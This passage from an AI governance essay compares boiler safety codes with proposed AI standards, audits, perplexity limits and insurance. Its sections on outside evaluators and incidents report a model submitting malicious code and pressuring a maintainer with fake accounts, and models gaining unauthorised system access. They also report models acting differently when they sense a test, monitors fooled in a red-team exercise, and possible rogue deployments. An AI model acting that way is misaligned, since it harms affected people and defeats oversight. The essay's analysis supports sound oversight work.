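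Companies therefore have a reason to want a standard, but the choice is less clear for everyone else. A harmonised standard would give companies more legal certainty, and national bodies would formally vote on it. But it would also move the drafting from experts appointed by a public authority to private committees where companies hold many of the seats. Those committees missed both of their deadlines for standards on high-risk systems. The code looks better for now, as long as the Commission is willing to question companies that claim to follow it.

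### Federal review before release

In January 2025 President Trump revoked an order by President Biden that had required developers of very powerful models to share safety test results with the government. The federal government later returned to testing by agreement. According to the consulting firm EY, it announced on 5 May 2026 that several leading developers would give NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation early access to their models. The White House had shelved an earlier draft order on the subject because officials and companies worried about its effect on innovation.

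On 2 June 2026, Trump signed the final order, titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026). The order invites companies to submit frontier models for assessment up to 30 days before they release them to trusted partners. It forbids any compulsory licence or permit for developing AI. A company can therefore decline the review, or release a model despite a worrying result, without breaking the order.

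The public cannot easily judge how demanding the review is. According to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, a White House official confirmed on 3 August that the administration had finished the review framework but gave no details. Some secrecy makes sense, since a list of tests for weapons knowledge could help people who want to misuse it. But a state would need to know what is in the framework before designating it as equivalent to its own rules. Nothing in the public accounts of the order suggests that it requires incident reporting, as all three states do.

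Liu (2026), in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, suggests another way for the review to become binding. NIST's voluntary cybersecurity framework of 2014 gradually gained force without a statute requiring companies to follow it. In 2016 federal auditors reorganised their yearly questions around it. In 2017 an executive order required agencies to use it, and the White House budget office gave them 90 days to report how they were using it. An agency that did badly risked trouble with its technology budget. Contractors then had to follow parts of the framework to win federal work, and several states later gave companies that complied with it a defence against data breach lawsuits.

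The government also buys AI, so it could require federal review of any model it uses. This requirement would bind developers by contract, which is how standards for boilers and wiring first became binding. It would matter most to companies that depend on federal customers. A developer that earned nearly all its money from consumers could give up the government's business, just as some factory owners had no interest in boiler insurance.

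Liu's second example shows how such a plan can fail. The Obama administration published voluntary privacy principles in 2012 and intended to turn them into law, but no member of Congress sponsored its 2015 draft bill. The government was not a large customer of the companies concerned, so it had no contracts to use as leverage. Purchasing power plausibly made the difference, though two cases cannot establish that. Rules that depend on an executive order also may not last, because a president can cancel the order as easily as Trump cancelled Biden's.

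### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a one-page accord with Trump after reports that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked into other companies' systems. The signers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which the White House later listed as SpaceX. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing" and refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start".

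Under Trump's AI accord, tech companies agreed to work with independent auditors to assess whether their AI systems behave as their designers intended, and to try to prevent those systems from getting into other systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". He said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety but did not name any members.

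The accord originally had no deadlines. The companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" for an independent board committee to meet by then to review its compliance.

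Each company writes its own minimum standards. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, describes controls that check a model's behaviour in critical areas and keep it from accessing systems "in unexpected ways". It does not set a common minimum, ask for public comments or require the companies to publish their standards. By contrast, the 1914 boiler committee had to agree on one text and print it, even though it included many manufacturers.

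Each company also hires its own auditor. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026), the head of an auditing firm, asks who will audit the auditors and calls this a giant loophole. Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and would gain from a rule requiring accreditation. The question is still a good one, because the accord's deadlines include neither qualifications for auditors nor a date for finishing an audit. A company could hire a firm on 31 December and still not have a completed audit a year later.

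The companies are to hire auditors a month before their minimum standards are due, so an auditor may start with no standards to audit against. An auditor hired early could help make the standards stricter, but would then be partly reviewing their own work when checking compliance.

The reported deadlines come with no penalty. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding". A company that missed a deadline would break no law, though the administration could criticise it or buy less from it.

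The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is even looser. Six countries and ten companies signed it on 9 November, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web, the signers promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but the agreement has no deadlines or common limits on risk. The countries could turn these promises into laws or conditions in their contracts. Until they do, the Paris Call can serve mainly as evidence of what leading companies consider responsible.

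### How the accord could come to bind

Congress could turn the accord into a statute, but some of its promises could become legally binding sooner. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so if one adds its new internal standards to its framework, California can fine it for breaking them. Other developers might also have to address the same practices, because a framework must describe the developer's approach to "industry-consensus" best practices. Once six leading companies have agreed to hire outside auditors, it is easier to argue that doing so is one of those practices.

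A company can avoid this by leaving the new standards out of its framework. California's attorney general might then ask why, since the framework is supposed to cover internal governance. The company would have a lot of room to answer, because the statute only requires it to describe its approach.

A court could use the accord in a negligence case. SB 53 and the Illinois act both leave duties under other laws in place, so an injured person can still sue a developer that complied with both acts. If a model broke into a hospital's computers and its developer had never hired the auditor it promised, the hospital's lawyers could cite the other five companies' conduct as evidence of reasonable care. They would still have to prove that an audit would probably have prevented the break-in. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, even a developer that had hired an auditor could lose if the whole industry's precautions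 were inadequate.

The most immediate legal risk comes from what the companies announce. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If a large developer tells the public in January that an independent auditor is monitoring its models for such risks, but the auditor has no access to them, California can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. A company that misses the deadline and admits it would not face that penalty.

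## How far the comparison between boilers and AI models holds

In 1914 an inspector could work out a boiler's highest permitted pressure from a few measurements and a stamp on the steel, and a second inspector would get the same answer. No comparable calculation shows whether an AI model is safe. This is probably the biggest obstacle to copying the boiler code, but there are others. The older codes also relied on insurers with records of losses, products that changed slowly, experts outside the manufacturers, and the chance to correct a bad rule after an accident.

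### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a shared measurement in November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and to set common safety standards. Developers first train a model to predict text one token at a time, a stage called pretraining. Perplexity measures how well it predicts text it has not seen. If p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the passage has N tokens, then

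log-perplexity = −(sum of ln p over all tokens) / N

A lower score means better predictions. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score about 0.69. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, while OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8.

Pachocki wanted developers to agree on a limit that none would cross until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models. He expected "further transformative capabilities" at scores of about 0.68 to 0.7 but added, "I don't know what those capabilities will be" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). The boiler formula gave the pressure at which a sound shell should burst, and the code allowed a fifth of that pressure. Nobody knows what perplexity score would be equivalent to the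 bursting point, so a safety factor for AI models would be a guess. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's leaders repeated the proposal on 30 November without saying where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own scores and called the measure an excellent research tool, but described three drawbacks to using it as a limit. First, perplexity does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for solving problems and completing tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining scores, but scored 127 and 149 on an index of overall capability.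 Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored only 137 on the index, so a perplexity limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Kaplan's other objections concern how companies would respond to the limit. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, explains that a developer could change its training in ways that worsen the score without weakening the model, at almost no cost. Developers would also focus more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions.

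Gaming of tests is a harder problem for AI models than it was for boilers. Boiler makers wanted their boilers to look strong, and a water-pressure test could expose a weak one. But a developer subject to a capability limit would want its model to seem less capable than it is, and a poor test result cannot prove that the model can't do better.

Comparing companies is also difficult because they split text into tokens differently. Suppose two equally good models read the same passage, and −ln p adds up to 1,000 for both. If one company splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,500, their scores are 0.77 and 0.67. A limit of 0.7 would stop only the second company. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which gives Anthropic a commercial reason to dislike a limit per token. Dividing by characters instead of tokens would largely fix that problem,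 but Kaplan's point about reinforcement learning would remain.

Even an honest limit might slow progress less than its supporters hope. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability still rose about half as fast as it did for the best of these models overall. If that applies to the leading companies' models, a perplexity limit could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is not sure that it does, especially since companies under a limit would have more reason to look for improvements elsewhere.

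Perplexity is still useful for following one company's progress. A legal limit on perplexity would require developers to use the same text and the same unit, and someone else to run the test. Kaplan also wants to track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Those measurements reflect the danger more directly but are harder to standardise.

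American states already use a measurement that is easier to define, the number of computing operations in training, but it may be going out of date. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). California's law defines a frontier model as one trained with more operations than that, including later fine-tuning. If McCandlish's figures also include fine-tuning, some of the most capable models of 2026 fall outside that definition in the law's first year. Counting operations is a bit like rating a boiler by the weight of its steel, since a better design can do more with less.

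### What outside evaluators could establish

METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI, has examined Anthropic's models several times. In June 2026 it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release. The tasks were not hard enough to set an upper bound on what the model could do, so METR (2026) relied partly on earlier trends and information from Anthropic.

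In October METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that misalignment in its models, a tendency to pursue aims their developers did not intend, posed a low risk of catastrophe. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Limited ability is a reasonable ground for reassurance about the models of July 2026, but it will become a weaker one as models grow more capable.

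In early November, METR disagreed with Anthropic about whether Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models was low but finds it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. METR had seen the private version of the report and extensive other data. Two boiler inspectors who disagreed about the permitted pressure could measure the plate again, but more measurement may not settle a disagreement about what an AI threshold means.

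Models can also behave differently during a test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In one of those runs, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer.

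When the institute replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. The explanation matters because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass an audit and still be dangerous in use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

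Volkswagen caused a similar problem for regulators by programming diesel cars to cut emissions during laboratory tests. European regulators now test cars on the road as well. The equivalent for AI would be monitoring models in ordinary use, which requires much more access to a company's systems than a laboratory test does.

### Insurers without a loss record

Hartford could price boiler insurance because it knew roughly how many boilers there were and how often they exploded. Estimating how often an AI model causes harm is much harder. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The company eventually searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious, or about one incident per 120 million transcripts.

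Anthropic's first search covered only about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. In the British test, about one run in five involved unsanctioned actions. These rates measure different things, and neither measures what an insurer needs to know, the expected cost of a year's ordinary use. All four of Anthropic's incidents came from tests built by one evaluation partner, where a configuration error had left the internet connection on, so fixing that error would change the rate without making the models any safer.

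Insurers have excluded some AI risks and covered others. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, began offering optional clauses that remove harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked state regulators in 2025 for permission to use AI exclusions. A business whose insurer adopts such an exclusion has to pay for the harm itself or buy separate cover. That may make the business more careful, but the exclusion gives the insurer no reason to inspect the model.

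Other insurers do price and inspect AI. Since 2018, the reinsurer Munich Re has offered cover against an AI system performing worse than its seller promised. It can test the system on a defined task, such as detecting fraud, and estimate how often it will fall short. The startup Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company wrote its own standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, and links insurance to audits against it. The company is the closest parallel to Hartford and the early Underwriters Laboratories, and it has the same conflict of interest because it benefits when customers treat its standard as necessary.

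These products mainly suit ordinary commercial losses, such as a chatbot giving a customer the wrong price. Hartford could spread its risk because one boiler's explosion did not make another more likely. But thousands of businesses may use the same AI model, so one flaw could lead to claims from all of them at once. An insurer might collect premiums for years and then be unable to pay the claims.

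Nuclear power created a similar difficulty. When Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, private insurers were willing to cover only $60 million per reactor, and the government agreed to cover up to $500 million more. The insurers still had money at stake and a reason to inspect the plants. Congress could set up a similar scheme for AI, but cheap public cover would give developers less reason to be careful.

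### Ten doublings in one code cycle

METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that the length of software task AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR measures length by how long a skilled person would take, and counts tasks that a model completes half the time. If the pace held through one of the International Code Council's three-year cycles, the length would double ten times, making it about a thousand times longer. A model that can now manage a 27-hour task would be replaced by one that could manage a task that would take a person about 13 years of full-time work.

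That is an extrapolation, and the trend has changed before. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of capabilities grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Progress could speed up again or slow down. Software task length also doesn't measure danger, so a model that can complete tasks a thousand times longer would not necessarily be a thousand times more dangerous.

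Some rules would survive such a change better than others. The six percent rule for safety valves has lasted since 1914 because it limits a result without specifying the valve's design. A duty to report a dangerous AI incident within 72 hours can last in the same way. A list of tests for dangerous abilities may last only a few months. METR's hardest tasks, for example, could not set an upper bound on Mythos 5's abilities. A sensible statute would require testing and let a public body update the tests much more often than every three years.

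### Expertise inside a few companies

The people who drafted the boiler code could draw on insurers, universities, railroads and state inspectors, many of whom had examined boilers themselves. Much of the best evidence about frontier models is inside a few companies. In early 2026 METR assessed the risks from AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the work depended on access to the companies' most capable internal models and to non-public information. A METR researcher also spent several weeks inside Anthropic, playing the part of a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's existing monitors with modest effort, which an outside committee could not have learned from published papers.

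This makes a balanced committee hard to fill. A university researcher may know how to design a test but not how the newest model behaves, while a former employee may know more but still own shares in the company. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that outside scientists struggle to take part in discussions of standards because they have much less information than the companies. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view.

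Giving outsiders access does not necessarily make the evidence public. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving six METR staff almost the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), the company cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. But it could redact non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers could not check much of the basis for METR's conclusions.

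Inspection could be easier for AI than it was for boilers because there are only a few developers. California had to find and inspect boilers all over the state, whereas a government could place a permanent team inside each leading AI company. That would become harder if many more companies could train dangerous models.

### Waiting for the accident

The boiler code banned large lap seams after Brockton, and England banned combustible cladding on tall blocks of flats after Grenfell. AI rules have also followed incidents. On 30 September 2026, METR's president discussed an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face at a Senate subcommittee hearing called "Rogue AI" (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). The day before, six companies had signed the White House accord, which now has deadlines but no penalties.

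These incidents gave regulators a chance to learn before anything worse happened. But learning from accidents, as happened with the boiler code, depends on the damage staying limited. After the Brockton explosion, experts could investigate and states could change the rules. If a model escaped human control and could not be stopped, there might be no opportunity to revise the rules. Experts disagree about how likely that is, and Cotra describes the science of measuring it as "nascent".

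METR's findings from early 2026 suggest that the opportunity still existed then. METR concluded that AI agents inside the four companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or protected it from a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible in the following months.

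Engineers have sometimes written strict rules before a disaster. ASME published a code for nuclear vessels in 1963, 16 years before the accident at Three Mile Island. But its engineers already knew from decades of experience how pressure vessels fail. People writing rules for AI have to get some of that knowledge from near misses, so a company that hides a near miss does more harm than a boiler owner who hid a crack.

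### Names, minutes and seats

Publishing the committee's membership is the easiest remedy. The boiler code listed its advisers' interests, and the minutes of the 1896 electrical conference show who objected to what. An AI committee could publish the same information, along with each member's employer, clients and shareholdings.

The best objection is that if competitors and journalists can read the minutes, members may speak less frankly and settle the real questions at dinner, as M&M and its allies did in Chicago. Some discussions of weapons tests should also stay secret. These are reasons to delay or redact certain minutes, but not to hide who sits on the committee.

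The Massachusetts boiler board, where manufacturers have one seat in five, is a precedent for limiting the seats any one interest can hold. On a committee of 15, the same limit would give AI developers three seats. The other 12 might go to customers, universities, evaluators, insurers, trade unions and public agencies.

Finding 12 people who understand the technology and don't depend on the developers is difficult. Developers could easily get around a limit that counts only employees by using consultants, but a stricter test might exclude the people who know most. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR staff would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic under the rules for accountants, because of their social ties to Anthropic employees. The most practical compromise is to let experts with conflicts of interest give evidence and answer questions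 but keep the final vote for others. The electrical conference recommended this in 1896, and ICC still does it for most of its codes.

### Paying for independent experts

The EU already funds four organisations, including consumer and trade union groups, to take part in standards work, while METR relies on donors. Public money could pay more outside experts to attend every meeting and run their own tests. This matters when a developer can assign a whole team to one clause of a standard.

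Money alone would not give those experts access to the models, and the government or donor paying them could influence which questions they study. A levy on the largest developers would be more stable than yearly grants, provided that a public body collected and distributed it. A developer would then help pay for its critics but could not stop the payments after a bad report. The United States has funded oversight of company auditors this way since 2002, when Congress responded to the Enron scandal by creating an oversight board funded by fees on listed companies.

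### Auditors the developer does not choose

Both Illinois and the White House accord let developers choose their own auditors. In September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed embedding evaluators such as METR in AI companies and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, whereas Anthropic can withdraw METR's access. Gyges is right about METR's authority, but METR has published criticisms of Anthropic, which suggests it is not merely friendly. The arrangement would be much stronger if a statute guaranteed METR's access.

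There is experimental evidence that it matters who chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment run with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, where factories had chosen and paid the firms that audited their pollution. For a random group of factories, the regulator assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

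The regulator changed several things at once, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of random assignment. It also depended on a reading that a second team could repeat, and an AI auditor's judgment that a company's monitoring is adequate is harder to recheck. With only a few qualified firms, random assignment would offer little real choice, and a developer might get an auditor who knows little about its systems. An agency could start by assigning auditors from an approved list and having a second team repeat a sample of their tests.

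### Expiry dates

The American National Standards Institute requires the bodies it accredits to revise, reaffirm or withdraw their standards, normally every five years. Lawmakers could go further by making a test method's legal force expire after, say, 12 months unless a public body renewed it. This would avoid repeating OSHA's experience with its 1971 chemical limits.

An expiry date can also reward delay. Companies that dislike a rule would only need to block its renewal, and the EU has already postponed its duties for high-risk AI while the standards were unfinished. Lawmakers can address this by choosing carefully what happens after a rule lapses. California's boiler orders let an owner install a boiler without ASME's stamp, but only after a joint inspection and with a larger safety factor. Similarly, the law could require a developer whose approved test had expired to get a regulator's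 permission case by case until a new test was ready. Companies would then want the drafters to finish on time.

### Government drafting and the risk of acting too early

A government can also write the standard itself, as Massachusetts did for boilers in 1907 and NIST did for AI risk management. This gives the public somebody to hold responsible. But governments may lack the staff to do it well, and officials have their own reasons to avoid difficult changes. British officials kept a misleading fire classification in their guidance for years, and the White House has told NIST to remove topics from its framework. Having publicly appointed experts write the standard, as the EU did for its code of practice, seems better than leaving it to a company committee or a small government office working alone.

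The strongest argument against all binding standards at this stage is that they would write immature methods into law. For example, OpenAI's perplexity scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase. A perplexity limit written in 2023 would have reflected almost none of the progress that came from reinforcement learning, and regulators might have believed that capabilities were standing still.

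Early standards can also protect incumbents. Large developers already have testing teams and could comply most cheaply with rules that copied their own procedures. A smaller company with a safer but unfamiliar method might have to prove itself to a committee of its competitors, as Hydrolevel did. California's revenue threshold spares small firms much of the cost, but only by applying weaker rules to them.

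These objections are persuasive against a single fixed capability limit in 2026, but much weaker against requirements to produce evidence. Cotra thinks this evidence has to come before useful standards. Legislators could require developers to report incidents and near misses, publish perplexity in a common unit along with other capability scores, and give outside evaluators access that the company cannot withdraw. None of these duties depends on today's tests being good enough, and the results would show where the tests fail.

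Developers would object that some of this information helps competitors, the reason Anthropic gave for its redactions. A regulator could receive the full version and publish a shorter one. California's boiler orders likewise required insurers to send the state their inspection reports, so the state did not have to rely on the boiler owner's account.
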